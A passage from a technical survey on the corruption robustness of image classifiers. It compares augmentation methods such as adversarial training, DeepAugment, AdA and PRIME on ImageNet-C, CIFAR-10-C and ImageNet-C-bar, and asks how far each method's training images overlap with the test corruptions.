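| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152, plain | 45.0 | 33.2 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0 | 31.5 | 35.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| AlexNet, plain | 21.1 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial | 22.2 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

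Ordinary adversarial training lowers average accuracy by ten points on both ResNets and leaves very little accuracy on fog and contrast. It does help with some corruptions. On the ResNet-50, accuracy rises from 45 to 53% on pixelation and from 53 to 56% on JPEG compression.

Universal adversarial training nearly doubles accuracy on the three noise corruptions but lowers it by almost a point on the other 12. Rusak and colleagues report that it seems to increase robustness slightly, which is true only of the average over all 15. It is another method that gains mainly on the noise corruptions without using random noise.

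These networks were trained against fairly strong attacks, and the adversarial ResNet-50 is only 60.5% accurate on clean photographs, compared with 76.1% for the plain one. This lower starting point may explain part of its deficit on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier studies used ready-made robust networks without tuning ε, the largest perturbation allowed in training.

They tested this on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18, first limiting how much any single pixel value could change. A limit of 8/255, the usual choice, gave 73.8% accuracy, slightly below the plain network's 74.6%. Lowering the limit to 1/255 raised accuracy to 82.7%. Limiting the total length of the perturbation instead worked slightly better, giving 83.4% at a limit of 0.1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, a perturbation of that length would change each pixel value by less than half a brightness level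 out of 255.

Their scores for individual corruptions allow a breakdown by category (accuracy in percent; the adversarial row uses a length of 0.1):

| Training | All 15 | 3 noises | 12 non-noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
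| Adversarial, small perturbations | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 63.5 |

The better Gaussian recipe leads adversarial training by 1.6 points overall, but the two are level on the non-noise corruptions. Kireev and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, without prior knowledge of the corruptions, gets almost the same results as direct Gaussian augmentation. Leaving out the noise category strengthens their case, since Gaussian training has an obvious advantage there.

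About two thirds of the gain from adversarial training comes from the noise corruptions. The plain CIFAR network is much weaker on noise than on any other type of corruption, so it has more room to improve there. Performance on fog and contrast gets worse even with the smallest perturbations Kireev and colleagues tried (length 0.01), so strong attacks are not the only cause of those losses.

The two Gaussian rows are also relevant to noise training, on which Ford and colleagues disagree with Rusak and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues trained both networks from scratch, so pretraining can't explain the 4.5-point difference between them. Keeping half of each batch clean seems to matter a great deal, although the two recipes also used different noise strengths. Ford and colleagues' recipe falls between the two, because it varied σ down to zero.

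Small perturbations help much less on larger images. Kireev and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, after searching for the best ε. Average accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 47.5% to only 47.7% with the limit on single values and to 48.4% with the limit on total length. They chose these settings on the test corruptions, but choosing them on the four extra corruptions gave the same accuracies. Small perturbations thus avoid the large losses that Rusak and colleagues found, but they improve accuracy little on ImageNet photographs.

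ANT 3x3 did far better in the same comparison. It scored 57.7%, ahead of 55.2% for Gaussian noise on half of each batch, but the ANT network started from pretrained weights and the Gaussian one did not. Kireev and colleagues also tested the networks on images without added noise, using the ImageNet-R images from these 100 classes. The plain network and adversarial training with the limit on total length both scored 33.2%, Gaussian training 32.6% and ANT 3x3 33.3%.

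## Distortions made by neural networks

ANT adds a noise pattern from its generator to a photograph. Other augmentations pass the photograph through a deliberately damaged neural network and train the classifier on the result. None of their operations is called noise, so comparing their names with those of the test corruptions can't reveal an overlap, even though the resulting images could be grainy.

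### DeepAugment

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which uses two existing networks that take in a picture and return a picture. EDSR is a super-resolution network, trained to add detail to coarse images. CAE is a compression autoencoder, which reduces an image to a compact code and rebuilds the image from it. DeepAugment damages both networks in two ways:

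- It changes their weights, the numbers learned in training, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them.
- It changes their activations, the intermediate values computed for a particular image, for example by reversing the signs of a random selection or setting some to zero.

The pseudocode redraws the weight damage for about one image in 20 and the activation damage for every image. Each training photograph goes through each network once, which gives two distorted copies of ImageNet. The classifier then trains on both copies and the clean originals. Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose the distortions carefully or tune them.

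The results for a ResNet-50 are below, with the values in each row in the same order as the corruptions.

| Corruptions | CE, plain | CE, DeepAugment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot, impulse noise | 80, 82, 83 | 49, 50, 47 | 31 + 32 + 36 = 99 |
| Defocus, glass, motion, zoom blur | 75, 89, 78, 80 | 59, 73, 65, 76 | 16 + 16 + 13 + 4 = 49 |
| Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 78, 75, 66, 57 | 64, 60, 58, 51 | 14 + 15 + 8 + 6 = 43 |
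| Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | 71, 85, 77, 77 | 61, 76, 48, 67 | 10 + 9 + 29 + 10 = 58 |
| All 15 | | | 249 |

DeepAugment's noise CEs are about as low as the 51, 47 and 55 from speckle training. Unlike speckle training, it also lowers the CE on every other corruption, and error on clean images falls from 23.9% to 23.3%. Its average CE on the 12 non-noise corruptions is 63.2, compared with 75.7 for the plain network and 72.8 for speckle training. Its mCE is 60.4, and noise accounts for 40% of the total reduction relative to the plain network.

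The noise corruptions matter more in the comparison with AugMix. DeepAugment's mCE is 4.9 points lower, but its lead on the non-noise corruptions is only about 1.8 points. AugMix has lower error on motion blur (59 against 65) and zoom blur (64 against 76). On blurry or foggy pictures, the difference between the two is therefore likely to be much smaller than the mCE gap.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained with each network separately. These are average CEs by category:

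| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | 12 non-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| EDSR only | 55.7 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| CAE only | 60.0 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 68.3 |
| Both (DeepAugment) | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| AugMix | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Each network alone greatly improves performance on the noise corruptions, so the gain does not depend on one architecture. The networks differ most on the digital corruptions. EDSR lowers the CE on pixelation from 77 to 46, while CAE lowers it only to 63. CAE does not help with JPEG compression (78, against a baseline of 77), even though it is a compression network. A network's purpose is evidently a poor guide to which corruptions its damaged output will resemble.

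Adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowers mCE by another 6.8 points, to 53.6. Only 11% of that gain comes from the noise corruptions, so in this combination AugMix mainly improves robustness to the other corruptions, where DeepAugment helps less.

DeepAugment's results are mixed on tests without artificial corruptions. On Real Blurry Images, its error is 54.2%, compared with 58.7% for the plain network and 56.9% for speckle training. It makes 45 fewer mistakes than the plain network on 1,000 photographs, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. On StreetView StoreFronts, DeepAugment raises error under the training conditions from 27.2% to 30.5%, and it is also worse than the plain network on all four shifted sets. On DeepFashion Remixed, its average score over the shifts rises by 1.2 points, less than the 2.1-point rise under the training conditions.

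### Noise2Net and random filters

DeepAugment needs two trained networks and has to prepare its images in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues' variant, Noise2Net, needs neither. It passes each image through four blocks, each of which computes

Block(x) = x + ε·f(x)

where f is a small convolutional network with random weights that nobody has trained. The strength ε is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75. Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch and new kernel sizes and spacings every epoch. Each image in a batch gets its own random filters, so the augmentation can run during training without giving a whole batch the same distortion.

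The formula looks a little like speckle noise, which can be written as x + x·g, but g is a fresh random number at every pixel. In Noise2Net the randomness is in the filter, which then treats every part of the picture alike. The simplest case is a single random convolution. This is the core of RandConv, a related method that *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) uses alongside the CAE half of DeepAugment to train networks on pictures of spacecraft. RandConv draws a kernel 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide and blends the filtered image with the original. If f in Noise2Net were one such convolution on a single-channel image, a block would multiply the image's content at each spatial frequency w by

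1 + ε·K(w)

where K(w) is the filter's response at that frequency. This can strengthen or weaken detail that is already in the photograph, but it cannot add detail at a frequency where the photograph has none. Gaussian noise adds some at every frequency. The actual blocks are nonlinear and can create new frequencies, though only out of the image's own content.

Noise2Net therefore need not produce anything like sensor noise, despite its name. A row of ImageNet-C results would help to check this, but the paper's supplement gives Noise2Net no separate row. It reports error on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes:

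| Training | ImageNet-R error, % | Ordinary photographs, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| EDSR only | 60.3 | 7.9 |
| CAE only | 58.5 | 7.6 |
| EDSR and CAE | 57.8 | 7.5 |
| Noise2Net | 57.6 | 7.2 |
| All three | 56.0 | 7.4 |

Noise2Net performs about as well as the two trained networks combined. Its 0.2-point lead is about 60 of 30,000 images, which is too small to matter. Its 6.3-point gain over the plain network is large, and overlap with pixel noise cannot easily explain it. These results support using random distortion to make a classifier less dependent on texture, but they don't show how Noise2Net would perform on the three noise corruptions.

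### AdA: choosing the damage that hurts most

DeepAugment and Noise2Net damage their networks at random. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, proposed AdversarialAugment (AdA), which searches for small weight changes that make the classifier fail. The objective is

min over θ: average of [ max over δ of L( f(c(x; φ + δ)), y ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ν·‖φᵢ‖ in every layer i

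Here c is the image-to-image network with original weights φ, δ is the change to those weights, and f is the classifier with weights θ. The limit ν is 0.015, so no layer's weights can move by more than 1.5% of their overall length. For each image, AdA does the following:

1. It starts from a random δ within the limit.
2. It adjusts δ to raise the classifier's loss, in ten steps for CIFAR-10 or three for ImageNet, and scales δ back whenever it exceeds the limit.
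3. It passes the image through the altered network.
4. If the result differs too much from the original, it blends some of the original back in.

The classifier trains on the final image. AdA finds a separate worst case for each image, as ordinary adversarial training does, but it alters the weights of the image-to-image network instead of adding anything directly to the pixels.

Calian and colleagues used EDSR and CAE with the same pretrained weights as DeepAugment. They added two networks of their own, a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels and a VQ-VAE, which is a different kind of autoencoder. They trained ResNet-50s on images shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels to save computation, and ran every method in one codebase. In the table, the ImageNet-C columns by category give error rates in percent, and only the last column is divided by AlexNet's errors.

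| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | 12 non-noise | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.0 | 71.4 | 53.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 82.4 |
| AugMix | 72.5 | 66.3 | 48.6 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 52.5 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 | 57.9 | 73.0 |
| AdA, all four networks | 78.6 | 68.5 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 54.7 | 75.0 |
| DeepAugment + AdA | 47.8 | 62.8 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 65.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 50.7 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 70.1 |
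| All three methods | 48.5 | 58.5 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 49.2 | 62.9 |

AdA slightly increases error on noise corruptions but reduces it in every other category, most of all on digital corruptions. Its mCE is two points higher than DeepAugment's, but its error on the 12 non-noise corruptions is about three points lower. Calian and colleagues acknowledge that AdA alone generally doesn't improve mCE over the other augmentations, but on ImageNet this is due entirely to the noise category.

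DeepAugment's results here also differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its whole mCE advantage over AugMix now comes from noise, since the two are level on the other corruptions. Noise accounts for 57% of its reduction in plain error, and its benefit on digital corruptions nearly disappears, with error on JPEG compression rising from 55.9 to 63.8%. The smaller training images may be the reason. The claim that DeepAugment improves all categories depends partly on the training set-up, but its large noise gain appears in both codebases.

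The CIFAR-10 results show the same effect on rankings. DeepAugment has a slightly lower average error on CIFAR-10-C than AugMix (11.9% against 12.3%), but a higher one when the noise corruptions are excluded (11.7% against 10.0%). Adding DeepAugment to AugMix gives an error of 8.0%, and adding AdA with EDSR instead gives 9.4%, but without the noise corruptions both combinations have an error of 7.8%. On all corruptions, the three methods together reach 7.83%, which Calian and colleagues report as a new best result, although adding AdA to the other two lowers the error by less than 0.2 points.

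AdA helps with noise on CIFAR-10, unlike on ImageNet. With EDSR alone, it lowers error from 43.0% to 26.8% on noise and from 26.0% to 12.6% on the other corruptions. Kireev and colleagues found a similar difference for ordinary adversarial training, which helped much more on small images than on ImageNet photographs.

Calian and colleagues also tried random weight changes without the search. Average error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.4%, compared with 29.4% for plain training, and they conclude that random sampling is not enough. That is true of changes this small, but DeepAugment's random changes are far more drastic and work without a search.

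### How to judge overlap without a formula

One can write down the distributions of speckle and uniform noise and compare them with those of the test noises, but there is no such formula for the distortions a damaged network produces. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the augmentations in AugMix and DeepAugment are "disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions". This fairly describes the recipes, but it doesn't establish that the resulting images differ from those in ImageNet-C.

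Calian and colleagues' theory in fact depends on their being alike. Their guarantee requires "corruption coverage": any set of corruptions that has some chance of appearing in the test must also have some chance of appearing in training. They then relax this to allow for partial coverage. For an idealised version of AdA with unlimited training data, the bound is

expected error ≤ γ + (1 − a)

where a is the probability that a test corruption belongs to the covered set, and γ is the share of images so close to a class boundary that even a mild distortion could change the correct label. The guarantee gets weaker as more of the test falls outside what the augmentation can produce. In this account, overlap with the test is the reason the method works. That is not a fault in itself, because a broad augmentation may also cover corruptions that nobody has put in a benchmark.

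Calian and colleagues tested coverage in practice on 640 pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For each pair, they adjusted the weights of EDSR or CAE to make the network's output for the clean image as similar as possible to the corrupted image. They measured this by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. EDSR averaged 0.91 and CAE 0.84, and both approximated most of the 15 corruptions well, except for brightness and snow.

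This shows that the networks can imitate the corruptions when given them as targets, but not how often they do so in training. The search only lightly penalized large weight changes, whereas AdA's training strictly limits them. A mildly corrupted image is also quite similar to the clean one, so the scores need to be compared with that starting similarity.

Another approach is to work out what distortions a network can produce. A convolution does the same calculation at every position, so away from the borders, a purely convolutional network turns a flat grey area into another flat area or a repeating pattern, whatever its weights. Changing the weights can exaggerate grain already in a photograph but cannot create independent grain on a blank surface. Randomly changing the activations can create such grain if the changes differ between positions. DeepAugment alters both weights and activations,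 while AdA alters only weights.

The noise results fit this explanation. With the same pretrained CAE, DeepAugment lowers the average noise CE from 82 to 60, while AdA raises noise error from 76.0 to 91.1%. With EDSR, DeepAugment again makes a large improvement and AdA makes none. But other differences confound the comparison, since AdA's changes are smaller and adversarial, its classifier trains only on altered images, and with CAE it also loses 18 points of accuracy on clean photographs. One CIFAR-10 result counts against the explanation, because small random changes to EDSR's weights lowered noise error from 43.0 to 37.6% and did not improve results on the other corruptions. A better test would be to train separately with DeepAugment's weight damage and with its activation damage. Passing a plain grey image through the damaged networks would be a quick first check for grain.

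The image-to-image network's training can also be misleading. Calian and colleagues trained their U-Net on images with 2 to 35% of the pixels set to zero, which is much like impulse noise. Their classifier saw only the U-Net's altered output, and its ImageNet error on impulse noise rose from 80.1% to 92.8%. They also describe the opposite case, in which Wong and Kolter trained generative models on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions themselves and then trained classifiers on the output. That is exact overlap, although the classifier's recipe would list only a neural network.

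Measures based on sampled images avoid these problems because they need no formula. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, calculate the share of a corruption's energy that is in the high frequencies:

share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

C(x) is the corrupted image, and H is a filter that keeps only fine detail. Yin and colleagues average the frequency share over 5,000 images per corruption. The same calculation would work on DeepAugment's images, but two distortions can have the same frequency share and still differ, as they showed with fog noise. Mintun's minimal sample distance instead compares images in a network's feature space. Mintun plotted it for Patch Gaussian, AutoAugment and AugMix but not for DeepAugment, and cautions that it does not cover more complicated methods such as Stylized ImageNet.

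Public leaderboards mostly rely on the augmentations a recipe names to identify overlap with the test corruptions. RobustBench, which ranks models on CIFAR-10-C, notes that one of Kireev and colleagues' models was trained on noise that is also in the test. It has no such note for NoisyMix, which also trains on white noise. Its note on AdA covers only the extra data used to pretrain the image-to-image networks.

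### Low noise error is weak evidence of overlap

It is tempting to infer overlap from the results themselves, since DeepAugment and speckle training reach nearly the same noise CEs. But a classifier can become robust to noise without seeing anything like it. Saikia and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · sum of |a(i, j+1) − a(i, j)| + |a(i+1, j) − a(i, j)|

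where a(i, j) is the output of the network's first layer at row i and column j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring positions, which is the effect that pixel noise has on this layer. The training images contained no noise. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, adding the penalty to AugMix lowered average error from 40.9 to 35.9%, with gains on all the high-frequency corruptions, including noise. It also raised error on clean images from 11.8 to 14.8% and made fog, contrast and brightness worse. Even training on changes of contrast, which look nothing like grain, improved results on some of the noise corruptions.

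More training data can have the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues report noise CEs of 49, 50 and 51, almost identical to DeepAugment's, for a larger network, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures.

Comparing a method's gains on noise with its gains on other corruptions is more informative than looking at the noise score alone, but it isn't decisive. The table shows average reductions in CE, calculated from Hendrycks and colleagues' results. The baseline for the Instagram row is the same ResNeXt-101 without Instagram pretraining, and the baseline for the other rows is the plain ResNet-50.

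| Method | 3 noises | 12 others | Noise share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle training | 30.7 | 2.9 | 72% |
| DeepAugment | 33.0 | 12.5 | 40% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 14.7 | 5.8 | 39% |
| Instagram pretraining | 19.3 | 13.8 | 26% |
| AugMix | 14.7 | 10.8 | 25% |

Speckle training clearly stands out. DeepAugment's noise share is well above AugMix's but about the same as Stylized ImageNet's, which adds no pixel noise. A broad augmentation would be expected to produce gains across many corruptions, and it could still include some grainy images. DeepAugment therefore seems likely to have some near overlap with the noise corruptions, but its results cannot show how much. It also improves performance on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are deliberately different, though by less than on ImageNet-C.

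### Synthetic images and diffusion models

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still one of the main ways to improve corruption robustness, though its own method works on the classifier's internal pathways. Newer methods also use neural networks to generate whole training images. For example, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* combines synthetic images with style transfer, the technique used to create Stylized ImageNet.

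Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so using them to train a classifier may also overlap with the noise corruptions in a benchmark. Their finished images should contain little noise, so training on them need not resemble training on Gaussian noise. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features. It reports that both the synthetic images and the feature matching improve robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

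That result concerns deliberate attacks, not ImageNet-C. If someone applied the method to corruptions, the classifier would learn from a network trained on Gaussian noise at many strengths. It could gain some noise robustness from that network's features without training on noisy images, and comparing the training images with the test images would not reveal this.

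## Measuring overlap between training and test

An augmentation's name doesn't show whether its images resemble those of a test corruption, and a good score on noise is weak evidence either way. In 2021, two groups proposed direct measures. The minimal sample distance, from Mintun and colleagues, compares the images that an augmentation and a corruption produce. The overlapping score, from Laugros and colleagues, compares a network trained on one corruption with a network trained on another.

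### A distance between image changes

Mintun first ran a small experiment on motion blur with CIFAR-10 images. Each network trained on a single basic operation, such as shifting or recolouring the picture, with several altered copies overlaid as in AugMix. No network saw motion blur in training. Networks trained on geometric operations still did much better on it than a network trained on clean images, while colour operations gave no benefit. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture smears it, much as a moving camera does.

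To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun takes a classifier trained with only routine augmentation and records the values in its last hidden layer, just before the output. Write h(x) for these values on image x. The feature of an image change t, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, is

F(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Subtracting h(x) removes most of the picture's content and leaves the effect of the change. Two changes count as similar if their features are close, even if they alter the pixels differently.

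An augmentation is random, so it has many features, one for each draw of its settings. The obvious way to compare it with a corruption is to average the features of each and measure the gap between the averages. Mintun tested this on a mixture of two training augmentations, impulse noise and motion blur, with impulse noise as the test corruption. Suppose a share p of the training changes are impulse noise, and let I and B be the average features of impulse noise and motion blur. The gap is then

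‖p·I + (1 − p)·B − I‖ = (1 − p)·‖B − I‖

which grows in a straight line as p falls. The network's error on impulse noise did nothing of the kind. It stayed low until p was almost zero, probably because networks are good at memorising rare examples.

The minimal sample distance therefore uses only the closest augmentation:

distance = minimum over a in A of ‖F(a) − average of F(c)‖

Here A is a large random sample of augmentations, and the average is over random instances c of the corruption. One close sample makes the distance small, even if the others are far away. A recipe that adds noise to only a small share of its training images can therefore still overlap heavily with the test noise by this measure.

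### How well the distance predicts error

Mintun checked the measure on 512 augmentation schemes, one for each of the 2⁹ subsets of AugMix's nine basic operations (five geometric and four based on colour). For each scheme, Mintun trained a network on CIFAR-10, measured the network's error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and used 100,000 sampled augmentations to calculate the scheme's distance to each corruption.

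The table shows the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if the schemes closest to a corruption always have the lowest error on it and 0 if there is no relation.

| Category | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 |
| Blur | defocus 0.83, glass 0.69, motion 0.86, zoom 0.77 |
| Weather | snow 0.65, frost 0.66, fog 0.68, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | contrast 0.66, elastic 0.77, pixelation 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

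The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Mintun suggests that it is low for brightness because brightness is a single property that already varies a lot between ordinary photographs, so the features may represent it poorly. The low values for pixelation and JPEG compression matter more here, because noise training often helps on both. They also mean that the distance can't be used to determine whether posterizing overlaps with JPEG compression. Features from a different network, VGG-19, gave a similar pattern, though the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08.

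A correlation across these schemes doesn't prove that similarity lowers the error. A scheme with more operations is more varied, which may help in itself, and it is also more likely to produce something close to any given corruption. But the effects of individual operations are quite specific. Adding solarize, which inverts the bright parts of a picture, brings a scheme closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts does the reverse.

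In a second experiment that held the recipe constant, Mintun drew 100,000 random AugMix transforms, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on only the closest, only the farthest or a random selection. About 1,000 random transforms were enough to match ordinary AugMix training, which draws around five million. About 100 of the closest did slightly better than ordinary training, and the gain eventually reached about one percentage point. Training on the farthest transforms worsened performance by about five points. Having some similar images in training therefore matters a good deal, but adding more helps little, which supports using the minimum distance instead of the average.

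### Overlap outside the noise category

Mintun also measured three published augmentations. Patch Gaussian was close to the three noise corruptions, as expected, but also to glass blur. Despite its name, glass blur randomly moves pixels within small neighbourhoods, which makes the picture look grainy. Yin and colleagues attribute the large gains on glass blur from noise training to the loss of high frequencies. Its similarity to noise offers another explanation, which is compatible with theirs.

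The non-noise score also still includes one corruption that resembles noise, glass blur. In Ford and colleagues' experiment with corruptions applied in memory, Gaussian training gained 3.0 points on the nine non-noise corruptions, but only about 1.8 without glass blur. The gain for Rusak and colleagues' network trained at σ = 0.5 falls less, from 4.8 to about 4.2 points.

AugMix also overlaps with the test corruptions. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) shows that mixing shifted and sheared copies with the original produces images that resemble defocus and motion blur. On CIFAR-10, mixing in a solarized copy produces something like impulse noise. Near overlap may therefore partly explain AugMix's strong results on blur, even though its recipe contains no blur. That possibility weakens the argument for ranking AugMix above noise training by non-noise score alone.

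PRIME acts like a noise augmentation even though it includes no additive noise. It mixes random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes. Modas and colleagues left out additive noise because, they said, most benchmarks disallow it in training, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's rules permit uniform noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet with each component separately. The colour changes alone raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%, while accuracy on the weather corruptions stayed almost the same.

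The formula for the colour change suggests why:

new value = x + sum over n of βₙ·sin(πnx)

The βₙ are random numbers, and on ImageNet the method uses 20 consecutive values of n from a range that goes up to 500. Two pixels one brightness level apart differ by 1/255, so their positions on the sine wave differ by πn/255. When n is close to 255, that is about half a cycle, and the two pixels generally move in opposite directions. At exactly 255, the wave is zero at every brightness level, so neither pixel moves. A smooth patch of sky with tiny variations in brightness would become grainy. A perfectly flat area would stay flat, unlike with Gaussian noise, but the result is evidently close enough to train on. Modas and colleagues note that blending these colour changes with the clean picture produces images like shot noise.

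They also defined their own version of the distance. For each of 1,000 photographs, they compared 75 corrupted copies with 100 augmented copies and found the augmented copy closest to each corrupted one in another network's feature space. The average of these distances, multiplied by 1,000, was 25.4 for the clean photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. Comparing copies of the same photograph should also detect effects that differ from picture to picture, which Mintun's averaging can cancel out.

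Modas and colleagues treat a small distance between the augmentation and the test corruptions as a success, since it shows that the augmentation covers many possible distortions. Mintun and colleagues caution that the gains may not extend to other corruptions. Deciding between these readings requires test corruptions that are far from those in the first benchmark.

### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun built ImageNet-C-bar for this purpose, in five steps:

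1. Adapt 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators published online, each at ten severities.
2. For each corruption, form groups of five severities whose errors are spread about as widely as in ImageNet-C.
3. Assemble 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each. A plain network's average error on a candidate has to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
4. For each new corruption in a candidate, find the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and average these distances.
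5. Keep the ten corruptions that add most to the average distance.

Without the limit in step 3, the procedure would tend to select the hardest corruptions, because heavily damaged images are far from everything else. Step 4 uses the gap between averages instead of the minimal sample distance because it compares two corruptions, neither of which is meant to be broad. Mintun fixed the whole procedure before looking at results for any augmentation.

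The ten selected corruptions include checkerboard masks, sparkles, ripples of refracted light, wave patterns and several kinds of noise. Most of this noise is blotchy or cloudy instead of varying independently from pixel to pixel. The exception is blue sample noise, which scatters dark pixels over the picture.

The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50s, with all corruptions applied in memory. The last column is the average of the individual results for the nine corruptions other than blue sample noise.

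| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Blue sample noise | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 56.5 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 60.3 | 56.2 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 43.2 | 53.5 |
| ANT 3x3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
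| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 34.9 | 49.8 |

Patch Gaussian, AugMix and ANT are within 0.5 points of one another on ImageNet-C, but differ by up to 4.2 points on the new set. Patch Gaussian's gain over the plain network falls from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new set, ANT's from 9.3 to 3.8, and AugMix's from 8.9 to 5.3.

Mintun's other measurements had already shown some signs that Patch Gaussian overlaps with the test noises. On CIFAR-10, even its average feature is close to those of the three noises and far from those of the other corruptions. Patch Gaussian as a whole resembles noise, whereas AugMix produces a wide range of changes that occasionally come close to many corruptions. *AugMax* gives a similar explanation for ANT, that networks generalise best to test images like those they trained on. It therefore also compares methods on the 12 non-noise corruptions.

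Even the gains on ImageNet-C-bar are partly due to noise. Mintun notes that blue sample noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and may have been selected because the measure failed, perhaps because impulse noise adds bright pixels and blue sample noise adds dark ones. ANT lowers error on blue sample noise by 33 points, which is about 86% of its total gain on the benchmark. On the other nine corruptions, ANT improves on the plain network by an average of 0.6 points and Patch Gaussian by 0.3, compared with 3.0 for AugMix and 4.4 for DeepAugment.

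ANT changes average error only slightly, but its effects on some corruptions are large and go in both directions. It lowers error by 15 points on single-frequency waves and by eight on concentric waves, but raises it by more than seven on checkerboard. The ANT network is also the one Rusak and colleagues released, which was trained with different settings from the plain network here.

To show how much depends on the selection, Mintun also left out checkerboard, on which AutoAugment does best, perhaps because its geometric operations leave blank areas in the image. On the remaining eight corruptions, the plain network has an error of 57.4%, AutoAugment 57.3%, Patch Gaussian 57.2% and AugMix 54.3%. Most of the gains from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian therefore come from the two omitted corruptions, although dropping corruptions after seeing the results is not a fair way to rank methods.

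ImageNet-C-bar might be harder than ImageNet-C for any good network, even though the two are matched in difficulty for a plain ResNet-50. To check, Mintun tested five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. Three of them (EfficientNet-B0, ResNeSt-50d and a small vision transformer) had errors two to three points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. Noisy Student, a version of EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on its own labels, had about the same error on both, and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures was about one point worse on ImageNet-C-bar. So general difficulty can't explain why the augmented networks lost up to seven points. Noisy Student partly follows the same pattern as those networks, since its lead over the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.2, and its training combines new methods with augmentation.

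The result for noise is even clearer in the CIFAR-10 version, which has a partly different set of ten corruptions. Patch Gaussian lowers error from 27.0 to 17.0% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 27.1 to 23.8% on the new corruptions. All of that smaller gain comes from blue sample noise, where error falls from 42.9 to 9.0%. On the other nine corruptions, the plain network and Patch Gaussian both have about 25.5% error, because an increase from 42.9 to 59.5% on colour fringing offsets Patch Gaussian's improvements on several others. AugMix's error rises from 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C to 16.0% on the full new set.

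### Later results and new overlaps

Siedel and colleagues' latest work, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, repeats the comparison with other kinds of noise. It adds noise in patches to the training images of networks that already use Random Erasing, which blanks out a random part of the image. None of the added noise types appear in the test sets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

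| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.6 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| Random Erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| Random Erasing + noise | 85.0 | 81.4 | 62.4 | 55.9 |

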